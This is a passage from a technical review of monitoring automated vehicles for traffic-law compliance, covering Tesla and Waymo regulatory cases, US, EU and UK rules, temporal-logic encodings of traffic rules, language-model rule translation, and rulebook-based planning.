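|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a junction on red, or not staying stopped | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or driving the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turning lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege several violations, so the rows overlap. The complaints are also only allegations, and nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how far people drove with FSD on. Even so, several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently come to a complete stop before entering the junction.

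These cases did include collisions, but a distance monitor would often have detected them too late. A monitor that checks the strip of road ahead reacts to a crossing car only when that car enters the strip. A crossing car at 15 m/s covers a 3-metre width in 0.2 seconds, while the monitored car, travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², would need 2.5 seconds to stop. RSS and online verification consider the crossing car earlier, but at a signalled junction they need the colour of the light to determine who has priority. Some drivers complained that FSD had failed to detect or display the correct colour. A monitor that used the same reading would also have got the priority wrong.

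When a car drives on the wrong side of the road, a monitor that measures distances to detected road users raises no alarm until an oncoming vehicle comes within range. Two cars heading towards each other, each travelling at 20 m/s, need 100 metres between them to stop if both brake at 4 m/s². If the monitor can only brake, the car that made the error stops in the opposing lane.

By 3 December 2025, the number of complaints had risen to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter with detailed questions for Tesla. The investigation was still active in 2026, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, a report on a separate Tesla case concerning poor visibility. NHTSA has upgraded that case to an engineering analysis, the more thorough second stage of an investigation.

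A September 2026 petition to NHTSA alleges that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes for a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles. The claims are few and untested, but a monitor could check compliance with the school-zone limit using only the car's speed, its position and the hours when the lower limit applies.

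### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Eight Waymo cars entered such lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a related incident, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers in them. The DMV called their operation on freeways "an imminent hazard to public safety".

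Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over the same problem, issued after cars drove past ramp-closure signs.

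A distance monitor has nothing to measure in an empty stretch of closed lane. It would react to a worker or a parked lorry further along, but a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s² needs 112 metres to stop. The closure is meant to keep traffic away from the workers so that their safety does not depend on a last-moment stop.

The second recall did follow a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic at a junction, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A distance monitor could at best have reduced the damage once the car was moving towards another road user. To prevent the mistake, a monitor would have to keep applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed a software update for this fault on 6 November.

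### What the law requires of the manufacturer

In its school-bus recall, Waymo reported a safety defect, reasoning that driving past a stopped bus may carry a higher risk of collision than remaining stationary. The recall did not depend on a federal rule about school buses, and Waymo left blank the form's field for a violated federal vehicle standard. In the United States, the states write traffic law, but NHTSA can treat a pattern of violations as evidence that a vehicle is defective.

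At state level, California has adopted new regulations that establish whom the police should hold responsible when a car has no driver. The California DMV announced them on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They were the largest change since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Preparing them took a year and three rounds of public comment, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* dates from April 2025 to February 2026.

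Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information from manufacturers in a separate type of notice. Wheelfront, a motoring site, objects that the noncompliance notice is not a ticket and carries no fine. That is a fair criticism of the notice as a punishment, but it is still useful because each violation an officer observes is now reported to both the company and the regulator. The freeway ban shows that the DMV can impose a much heavier sanction than a fine when violations recur.

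European rules focus more on what a manufacturer must demonstrate before the vehicle goes on the road. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, requires the driving system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, equip the vehicle to record specified events, monitor its vehicles in service, and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities.

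UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to obey traffic rules and store data about their use. The UN's later draft regulation for automated driving systems in general relies on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), audits of the manufacturer, and reporting once the system is in service.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, and it can impose penalties on the company responsible for a vehicle.

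None of these laws requires a runtime monitor. They specify results and evidence and leave the technical means to the manufacturer. A company could try to satisfy them with simulation, road tests and analysis of its driving logs, or it could include a monitor in its safety case. Under the British wording, a vehicle could be lawful as a product even if it occasionally breaks a rule, though a monitor for that rule would report each violation.

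### Evidence for a regulator and checks during the drive

A regulator mostly wants to know how often a fleet breaks a rule, why, and whether a change has helped, while a live monitor has to check whether the next few seconds of one car's plan are acceptable. The same formula can be used for both, but under different conditions.

Someone who examines a log has the complete trace. The question-mark verdict mostly disappears because the log extends past the deadline. Reviewers can also replay the video and correct a misread traffic light before they evaluate the rule, and they can take weeks to do it. In the school-bus case, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car receiving the fix, and police issued 12 citations in that time. A live check must use whatever the sensors deliver at that moment, and its result is useful only if it arrives before the car moves.

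NHTSA's questions to Tesla cover nearly everything a log would need to record. For each crash, the agency wants a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. It must include the traffic signals and lane markings as FSD perceived them, whether that perception was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what manoeuvre the system planned. A traffic-rule monitor needs nearly all of this information. If Tesla can reconstruct the signal state and the planned manoeuvre from stored data, at least some of that information existed in the car before the violation, and an onboard program could in principle have checked it.

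NHTSA's letter also asks Tesla to describe every warning that drivers receive when FSD takes an action that may violate a traffic law, including how long after detection the warning comes. When a human supervises the system, a monitor that only gives warnings could be valuable if the driver has time to react. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do at a red light. The request does not require Tesla to install such a monitor, but NHTSA will assess whether drivers had adequate warning.

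Records contain only the violations that somebody or something noticed. California's notices depend on an officer being present. The first school-bus event led to no citation, and Waymo found it by monitoring its own fleet. A company's log is more complete, but it can repeat the car's errors. On 12 January, any program that relied on the remote assistant's "No" would have classified the Austin manoeuvre as legal. The evidence that it was illegal came from video, and the school bus carried its own cameras to film vehicles that failed to stop.

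## Turning traffic law into formulas

Counting a fleet's violations, or checking a single plan against a rule, requires the rule as a formula. Legislators write for human readers, so somebody has to translate. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, divides this work into *codification*, which turns the structure of a sentence into logic but leaves terms such as "safe distance" undefined, and *concretisation*, which defines those terms through positions, speeds and times. Rizaldi and colleagues consider concretisation harder.

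### From a legal sentence to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalize a traffic rule in four steps. They gather information about the rule from statutes, court decisions and lawyers, restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, define its terms, and combine the terms into a formula. The restatement lets lawyers check the interpretation without reading logic.

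The red-light rule, Article 38(3) of the Chinese traffic regulations, and its exception for right turns that don't hinder anyone are short enough to take through these steps. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) encoded the rule for a testing tool, and Sun and colleagues reused the encoding in REDriver.

The condition has two parts, but the article states only one, the red light. A red light 200 metres away does not yet require the car to do anything, so the formula also has a 2-metre limit, which restricts the condition to cars close to the junction.

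The article prohibits passing. Sun and colleagues replaced this prohibition with a requirement to slow almost to a halt. Because slowing down takes time, they also had to add the 3-second deadline, which a prohibition that applies at every moment would not need.

Cars turning right get a clause of their own. With → for "if … then", the REDriver version of the whole rule is:

> G( red ∧ (stop line < 2 m ∨ junction < 2 m) ∧ ¬turning right → F<sub>[0,3]</sub> speed < 0.5 )
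>
> G( red ∧ (stop line < 2 m ∨ junction < 2 m) ∧ turning right ∧ ¬priority vehicle within 20 m ∧ ¬priority pedestrian within 20 m → F<sub>[0,2]</sub> speed > 0.5 )

Sun and colleagues call the numbers, none of which comes from the article, configurable constants that reduce the vagueness of the law.

### Trying the formula on cases

Before a car uses a formula, its author can work through a few situations where the legal answer is reasonably clear and compare.

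| Car facing a red light | Article 38(3) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Going straight on, stops 1 m before the line | allowed | satisfied |
| Going straight on, crosses the junction at 10 m/s | prohibited | violated |
| Going straight on, stops 4 m past the line | probably prohibited | satisfied |
| Turning right, road is clear, waits for green | allowed | violated |
| Turning right, cuts off a pedestrian who has priority | prohibited | satisfied |

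The formula gets the two plain cases right and has trouble with the other three. In the third row, a car is 2 metres from the line at 5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². It drops below 0.5 m/s after 2.25 seconds, well within the deadline, but stops about 4 metres beyond the line. The article does not define where "passing" begins, so whether the car is already passing is a legal question. Under the formula the driver complies, though perhaps nobody intended that result.

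In the fourth row, the formula clearly doesn't match the article. The article gives cars turning right a permission, which they can't violate by not using it, but the second clause turns it into a duty to move within 2 seconds. This makes some sense in a testing tool, since Sun and colleagues also wanted to find cars that hesitate for no reason. In an enforcement tool, the same clause could make a car turn when it has good reason to wait.

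The last row matters most for safety. The first clause never applies to a car turning right, and the second does not apply if a pedestrian with priority is within 20 metres. The formula therefore requires nothing of a car turning right near such a pedestrian, although the article requires the driver not to hinder anyone. Another article's formula may catch the same behaviour, but the formula for Article 38(3) omits half of the sentence it encodes. A third clause could restore that half, for instance by requiring a car turning right to slow down within 2 seconds whenever somebody with priority is near.

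The formula does catch a car that stops at the line and then sets off while the light is still red, as some of the Tesla crash reports describe. However, the 3-second deadline restarts when the car moves off, so a car accelerating at 2 m/s² travels about 10 metres before the verdict becomes "false". REDriver avoids most of this delay because it evaluates the planned trajectory and can check those 3 seconds before they happen.

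A more literal encoding would not need the three numbers. For cars that are not turning right, it could be G ¬(red ∧ before the line ∧ X past the line), which means that the car never goes from before the line in one scene to past it in the next while the light is red. This version needs a precise position for the line, and on recorded behaviour it gives no warning before the car crosses. But it shows that thresholds come partly from how an engineer encodes a rule, not just from vagueness in the law.

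The neighbouring rule on yellow lights shows how a threshold can be wrong. The LawBreaker formula requires a car that is less than 3.5 metres from the line, but has not reached it, to slow almost to a halt within 3 seconds. Sun and colleagues describe such a car as a safe distance away, but a car braking at 4 m/s² can stop before the line only if it is travelling below about 19 km/h. A car at 50 km/h would obey the formula by stopping about 17 metres past the line, in the middle of the junction.

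### German overtaking and motorway rules

Rizaldi and colleagues took a single paragraph of the German traffic code, the one on overtaking, and worked it out in great detail. They used Isabelle, a theorem prover, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. One sentence of the paragraph requires that a driver who moves to the left lane does not endanger anyone following there. Taken literally, "endanger" could cover any interference with the traffic behind. German court decisions are more lenient: the move is lawful if the following driver can slow down safely and there is no collision. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore interpreted the sentence as a duty to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind:

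> G( begin-overtaking → safe distance to the rear )

They still had to define overtaking and safe distance. They defined overtaking as a sequence of four moments, when the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again, and is fully back in its original lane. For the safe distance, they assumed that the car in front brakes as hard as it can and that the car behind does the same after a reaction time. They distinguished five cases by where each car stops, and proved in Isabelle that their checker accepts a distance exactly when no collision follows under these assumptions.

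Another sentence of the paragraph requires the driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues encoded this as an equivalence: the car starts to merge back if and only if the gap is large enough. When they ran the monitor on an overtaking manoeuvre from an existing trajectory planner, the car broke only this rule, because it merged some time after the gap had become large enough. The manoeuvre passed after they weakened the formula to "merge only if the gap is large enough", but the weaker formula no longer requires the car to return to the right lane. The sensible reading lies between the two, and they suggest expressing it in a logic with time intervals, which would mean choosing how many seconds "as soon as possible" allows.

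Maierhofer and colleagues formalized more rules but proved less about them. They took rules for German motorways from the traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national codes), court decisions and legal advice. They used metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time intervals to the operators, as signal temporal logic does, but works on true-or-false propositions. Their version also has operators that refer to the past. The safe-distance rule needs one because a driver is not at fault when another car has just cut into the gap. The formula suspends the duty to keep a safe distance if a cut-in began within the last 3 seconds. After that, the driver must have restored the distance.

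They then evaluated the formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from drone recordings of German motorways. Only 63% always kept a safe distance, 78% respected the speed limits, and about 37% obeyed all the rules together. Such figures can mean that people drive illegally or that the formulas are too strict. For the safe distance, illegal driving is the more plausible explanation, because the formula assumed a reaction time of only 0.3 seconds and required rather short gaps. Several other rules scored 100% because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, reversed or turned round, so the data did not test those formulas.

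The same research group later used MTL to encode right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions, according to Manas, Keser and Knoll's survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). The survey calls encoding a whole traffic code arduous and notes that most researchers begin with a subset such as motorway driving.

### Where the numbers come from

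Some traffic rules contain their own numbers. Speed limits do, and one of the German rules on solid white lines prohibits stopping less than 3 metres from the line. For most other terms, the engineer has to supply a value. These are some that Maierhofer and colleagues used, and list as user-defined parameters:

| Legal term | Value in the formula |
|---|---|
| Standing still | Speed within 0.01 m/s of zero |
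| Abrupt braking, with no vehicle ahead | Harder than 2 m/s² |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Driving so slowly as to impede traffic | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or recommended speed |

Authors choose very different thresholds for the same idea. REDriver counts a car creeping at 0.4 m/s as stopped, while the motorway formulas would treat it as moving. LawBreaker and REDriver both use 0.5 as the speed threshold, but LawBreaker's documentation lists speed in kilometres per hour and REDriver's lists it in metres per second. Either the threshold became 3.6 times higher between the two papers or one of the listed units is wrong. LawBreaker counts a pedestrian on a crossing as "ahead" within 5 metres, while REDriver's formula uses 20 metres.

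The safe distance varies even more. Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). With the values of Maierhofer and colleagues, the motorway formula gives a minimum gap of 11 metres. The RSS formula, with the cautious example values used earlier for a car at 72 km/h, gives 103 metres. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. The motorway formula assumes that both cars can brake at about 10 m/s² and that the rear car reacts within 0.3 seconds, whereas the RSS example assumes that the rear car takes a second to react and brakes at only 4 m/s². Readers need to know these assumptions to interpret a monitor's finding that a car "kept a safe distance".

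Whether it is acceptable to replace a vague term with a number depends partly on why the term is vague. Maierhofer and colleagues think that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records its surroundings, so precise rules would suit it. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* that drafters also choose open terms deliberately, so that the law can adapt to circumstances. On this view, a fixed number removes flexibility that the drafters intended.

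Each explanation fits some terms. Virginia's driving code prohibits following another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the condition of the road. A single distance in metres would misrepresent this rule, but a function of speed, traffic and road surface could approximate it fairly well. A ban on reckless driving, however, is meant to cover dangerous behaviour that nobody listed in advance, so no list of thresholds can replace it.

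### How much of a traffic code fits into formulas

Sun and colleagues designed LawBreaker's language around what a driver perceives. Its propositions use 17 variables and 16 functions, according to the REDriver paper. These represent things like the car's speed, the distance to the stop line and whether the traffic light ahead is blinking. Earlier testing tools described the scene from above, so a formula had to name each traffic light by its identifier on a particular map. A term like "the traffic light ahead" works at any junction, so the same formula can be used across the whole country.

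Sun and colleagues used this language to describe 57 of 60 Chinese traffic rules that constrain how a vehicle behaves. The other three were too vague, including a duty to obey ferry staff and rules on priority on mountain roads. They could test only 24 rules in the simulator, mostly because its maps lacked necessary features such as railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. Apollo broke 14 of the 24.

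The most thorough count for an American code is in *Scene Flow Specifications*, which covers all 207 numbered sections of the chapter on traffic in Virginia's driving code. It sorts them by what a formula would need:

| Sections of the chapter | Number |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to automated vehicles | 93 |
| Expressible from relations within single scenes | 87 |
| Partly expressible from single scenes | 8 |
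| Expressible only with memory of individual road users | 15 |
| Too vague to express | 4 |

The 93 sections that do not apply cover administration or human limits, such as a ban on driving for more than 13 hours in a day. Of the 114 that do apply, 87 (76%) need only relations visible in a single scene, like "the ego vehicle is in the opposing lane". The eight partly expressible sections each have at least one clause that such relations cannot express. These eight and the 15 in the next row, 23 sections (20%) in all, depend on who did what earlier. For example, when two vehicles reach a junction at about the same time, the one on the left must yield to the one on the right, so the monitor has to remember which two vehicles these were. Five of the 12 sections on right of way need this kind of memory. The specification language SceneFlow adds it, which raises the total to 110 of 114 (96%).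 The four remaining sections include the one on reckless driving, defined as driving so as to endanger "life, limb, or property".

LawBreaker also reaches about 95% (57 out of 60), although it has no comparable memory of individual road users. Differences between the two codes may explain part of this, but the main reason is probably what each language allows as a basic term. A high percentage is easy to reach if the basic terms can be as complicated as the law itself. LawBreaker, for example, has a ready-made variable for "a vehicle with priority is ahead". This reduces the Chinese article on junctions without traffic lights, which has rules for traffic from the right, turning vehicles and oncoming traffic, to a short formula which says to stop until no vehicle with priority is ahead. The difficulty moves into the program that computes the variable.

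Claims that a system "covers" a traffic code therefore need care, because a language may be able to express a rule that no one has encoded correctly, and even a correctly encoded rule may not be computable from sensor data. The right-turn rule in Article 38(3) is expressible, but its encoding omits the duty not to hinder others. Another Chinese rule, which requires the doors to be closed while the vehicle is moving, is very easy to write as a formula, but Sun and colleagues could not test it because the driving system had no sensor for the doors. *Scene Flow Specifications* counts Virginia's rule on following too closely as expressible, but leaves the meaning of "too close" to the software that interprets the camera images.

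The published counts mostly measure whether traffic laws can be written as formulas, and give little information about whether a car could evaluate those formulas on the road. LawBreaker took the positions of vehicles and pedestrians directly from the simulator, which provides exact values, because Apollo's own perception was still under development. To decide whether a pedestrian had priority, it calculated the area ahead of the car, looked for pedestrians there, and measured how far each was from a crossing. On a real road, the car would have to estimate all of these inputs.

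### Translation by language models

Traffic codes contain hundreds of provisions and legislators amend them, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave a language model worked examples that went step by step from a traffic rule to an MTL formula. They reported high accuracy on a small dataset they had assembled themselves, and intended a person to check the model's output.

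Zin and colleagues tried to automate this translation in 2026. They took 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line, and had GPT-4.1 translate each into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their prompt had the model work in four stages: identify who must do what under which conditions, describe the road scene implicit in the rule, write the logic, and put everything in a standard format with a short explanation. Human experts judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. A simpler prompt with 19 examples produced 12 correct translations, and a version that started from a simplified, more regular English produced 11.

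With 20 rules, a lead of three is weak evidence that the four stages are better. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better on the same task. The errors are more informative than the scores:

- The simpler prompt confused "and" with "or" in a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. The result described a lane whose traffic does both.
- No method captured the reason in a rule that prohibits drivers from starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.
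- Rules that extend over time lost their time. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, since Prolog has no temporal operators.
- Vague terms stayed vague. The model would write a condition called "safe distance" without giving a distance.

The model also did not reliably determine which rule prevails when two conflict. In Rizaldi and colleagues' terms, it can do much of the codification but leaves most of the concretisation to others. That may be the right division of labour, because if a model invented a plausible distance, the code would still run and nobody would notice that the number had no legal basis.

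In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, a larger study, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used written lists instead of formulas. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, list what a vehicle must and must not do in a given situation, based on 310 provisions of Chinese law. The model first has to determine which provisions apply, so they built a hierarchy of 227 labels, such as "T-intersection", and trained a short prompt for each.

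The F1 score measures how well the model matched provisions to labels. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that were correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that it found. Without the extra training, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct, for an F1 of 0.30. It tended to attach "intersection" or "crosswalk" to any provision that mentioned traffic lights, because they usually occur together. The trained prompts raised precision to 76% and F1 to 0.80, compared with an F1 of 0.51 for the best alternative.

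The derived requirements scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, roughly twice the scores of the best alternatives. These scores measure how many words the model's text shares with an expert's, so they are a poor guide to legal accuracy. For example, a requirement that wrongly omits "not" still shares almost all its words with the correct one.

Jian and colleagues also built a monitor from their method and used it in a competition with 20 automated vehicles, which drove on real roads among virtual traffic. The monitor flagged 85% of the vehicles for illegally crossing or straddling lane markings, and more than half for failing to yield properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Experts verified the results. This is better evidence than word overlap that the derived requirements can work in practice, although the 15 test scenarios covered only a small part of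 the law.

### Checking an encoding against the law

Whether a person or a model writes the formula, somebody has to establish that it means the same as the law. A proof in Isabelle shows that a program computes the safe distance as Rizaldi and colleagues defined it, but a court could still find the definition wrong.

Few lawyers read temporal logic, so Maierhofer and colleagues put an ordinary-language version of the rule between the statute and the formula. Lawyers can judge whether "recover the safe distance within a set time after a cut-in" is a fair interpretation of the statute, but they would not easily notice a misplaced bracket in the formula. Translating the sentence into logic therefore needs a different kind of check.

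Court decisions can serve as test cases for formalised traffic rules. The 20 German rules on solid white lines would reveal errors in many hasty encodings. For example, the formula "never touch a solid white line", which seems reasonable for a motorway, would report a violation in two cases where the law allows it. Drivers may cross a solid line that marks the edge of the carriageway, and properly stowed cargo may project over a solid line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and oncoming traffic is not at risk. The courts have also held that crossing the line does not in itself breach the separate ban on overtaking, which matters if a monitor has to report *which* rule the car broke.

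*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses *equivalence checking*, a method from chip design. The paper describes the same rule as an MTL formula and as a state machine, and a program searches for any behaviour that satisfies one but not the other. The example is a Chinese rule against crossing several lanes in succession, which the paper interprets as requiring at least 10 seconds between two lane changes in the same direction.

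A natural first formula is "when the car moves left, it must not have moved left in the last 10 seconds", with the same for moves to the right. The checker found a counterexample in which a car moves left, then right, then left again within 10 seconds. The third move violates the formula, but in the state machine the move to the right cancels the first move to the left, so the car has never crossed two lanes in succession. Wan and colleagues corrected the formula to account for the intervening move. The checker then compared the corrected formula with the state machine over 25 one-second steps, covering 16,666,625 states, and found no disagreement.

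This is a strong check against slips in logic, and it doesn't require a lawyer. It is weaker against misunderstandings, since the same people wrote both descriptions and may have misread the law in the same way twice. Wan and colleagues concede that the state machine could be wrong, but argue that people can easily compare a diagram with the original rule. The check also can't show whether 10 seconds is a suitable number, because two versions that contain the same unsuitable number will still agree.

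## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

Even a formula that matches its article of law can give a wrong verdict when another rule applies to the same situation. *Scene Flow Specifications* describes such a case from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In a recorded drive, the ego vehicle reaches a junction with stop signs first. An ambulance then arrives and runs its stop sign, and the ego vehicle lets it through. CARLA's developers had recorded the drive to show this behaviour, so the monitor should have found no violations. It reported none of the rule on yielding to emergency vehicles, but it reported one violation, by the ambulance, of the rule that whoever arrives second must wait.

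### How the false report arises

In simplified form, the two rules look like this, where *a* and *b* can be any two vehicles at the same junction:

> First come: G( *b* arrives after *a* → (*b* waits U *a* has left) )
>
> Emergency: G( *a* has emergency lights on → (*b* waits U *a* has left) )

The first-come rule makes the ambulance wait for the ego vehicle, and the emergency rule makes the ego vehicle wait for the ambulance. If either one goes, it breaks a rule, and if neither goes, they break both, because "until" requires the other vehicle to leave eventually. A monitor that joins its rules with "and" will therefore report a violation whatever the two vehicles do.

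An exception clause solves the problem:

> G( *b* arrives after *a* ∧ ¬(*b* has emergency lights on) → (*b* waits U *a* has left) )

The condition is now false for the ambulance, so the formula requires nothing of it. *Scene Flow Specifications* points out, however, that an ego vehicle which has failed to recognise the ambulance could still learn from the original report that somebody is driving out of turn, and prepare to stop.

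The verdict on the emergency rule was "satisfied" because the ego vehicle reached the junction before the ambulance. The published formula is narrower than the simplified one above and applies only to a vehicle that arrives when the ambulance is already at the junction. The verdict would therefore have been the same if the ego vehicle had driven into the ambulance's path.

### Why exceptions multiply

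Suppose two ambulances meet at the junction. The exception releases the later one from the first-come rule, but the simplified emergency rule makes each ambulance wait for the other. The emergency rule therefore needs a condition that *b* is not an emergency vehicle, and the exception in the first-come rule must apply only when *a* is an ordinary vehicle. A police officer directing traffic would require further changes to both formulas.

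Twelve rules form 66 pairs to check for conflicts, and the 114 sections of Virginia's code that apply to automated vehicles form 6,441. Most pairs never conflict, but someone has to establish that and then check each new rule against the existing ones. Some conflicts also involve three rules at once. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes listing every combination in advance as cumbersome and often intractable.

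### Exceptions inside the logic

Writing out the exceptions is still a reasonable choice for a small set of rules. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke distinguish an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where somebody breaks a rule that applies. Their version of the German red-light rule requires a car at a red light to stop before the line, then uses "or" to add an alternative that lets the car cross if a priority vehicle is behind it.

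The output is still true or false, which suits a monitor, but the added clause does not limit how far the car may go. A driver can satisfy it by rolling two metres over the line to make room, or by racing across the whole junction with an ambulance somewhere behind. In both cases the monitor returns "true" and does not record that the car passed a red light.

*Defeasible logic* keeps exceptions out of the individual formulas. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The rule author writes "whoever arrives second must wait" and "an emergency vehicle may go first" as separate rules, and states once that the emergency rule is stronger. *Deontic logic* adds operators for what is obligatory, forbidden and permitted. Temporal logic has no operator for permission, so an encoding can easily turn a permission into a duty, as happened with the Chinese right-turn exception. A reasoner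 that combines defeasible and deontic logic outputs a list of the duties and permissions in force, which a monitor can compare with the car's behaviour. Manas and Paschke mention work that modelled Queensland's overtaking rules in deontic logic, though it covered only written norms, not local driving customs.

These methods determine which rules apply, but they don't help when every available plan breaks one of those rules, as when a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid line.

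### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a method for such cases, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. In a *rulebook*, each rule is a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events, with zero for compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. Rulebooks deliberately have no concept of an impossible situation, because a car must do something even when all the outcomes are bad. For example, a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking still reduces the violation when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

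The rulebook also ranks the rules. Plan *x* is at least as good as plan *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) lists three relations between two rules. One can outrank the other, as avoiding collisions outranks using the turn signal correctly. They can have equal rank, or they can be incomparable, which means nobody has decided how they rank against each other.

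Take the broken-down van, with three rules and two candidate plans. The scores are invented for the example:

| Rule | Score measures | Plan A: wait behind the van | Plan B: cross the line and pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | Impact speed (m/s) | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line | Seconds over the line | 0 | 3 |
| Keep moving | Seconds at a standstill | 8 | 0 |

A monitor that joins the three rules with "and" rejects both plans. A rulebook compares them, and the result depends on the order:

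- If the order is collision, line, moving, the plans tie on collisions and plan A wins on the line. It would also win if the wait lasted an hour.
- If the order is collision, moving, line, plan B wins, because it avoids the standstill. Three minutes over the line would not change that.
- If nobody has ranked the line against moving, neither plan is better, and the choice is left to whoever builds the planner.
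- If an oncoming car would hit the ego vehicle during plan B, plan A wins under all of these orders.

If the line rule and the moving rule have equal rank, engineers can merge them into a single rule, for example by taking a weighted sum of their scores. With equal weights, plan B wins 3 to 8. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

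Censi and colleagues tested a similar choice on their planner, with a stationary vehicle partly in the way. When clearance from the vehicle outranked staying in lane, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When they swapped the two rules, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) removes the undecided cases by sorting the rules into ranked classes, so any two rules are either ranked or equal. Within a class, the plan with the smaller worst score is better. The planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest class, then only the next one up, then both, and so on until it finds a solution. The maximum number of combinations to try doubles with each added class, from eight with three classes to 4,096 with twelve.

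Unlike an ordinary monitor, which judges a single plan, a rulebook compares plans. A monitor that receives only one planned trajectory can report the trajectory's scores, but it needs at least one alternative, such as the car's own fallback, to determine whether a violation was justified.

### Computing the least bad plan

*Minimum-violation planning* searches for the best plan under such an order. Halder and colleagues do this for strictly ranked rules written in signal temporal logic. They compare plans *lexicographically*, meaning that a lower-ranked rule matters only when the plans tie on every higher-ranked rule.

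The usual method solves one optimisation problem per rule. It minimises violations of the top rule, then of the next rule without making the top one worse, and so on down the list. Halder and colleagues instead encode violations of all the rules in a single number. They divide the violations of each rule into a few levels and give each rule its own group of binary digits, with the most important rule at the front. In their example, which also involves a broken-down vehicle, collision gets one digit, progress three and staying in lane two.

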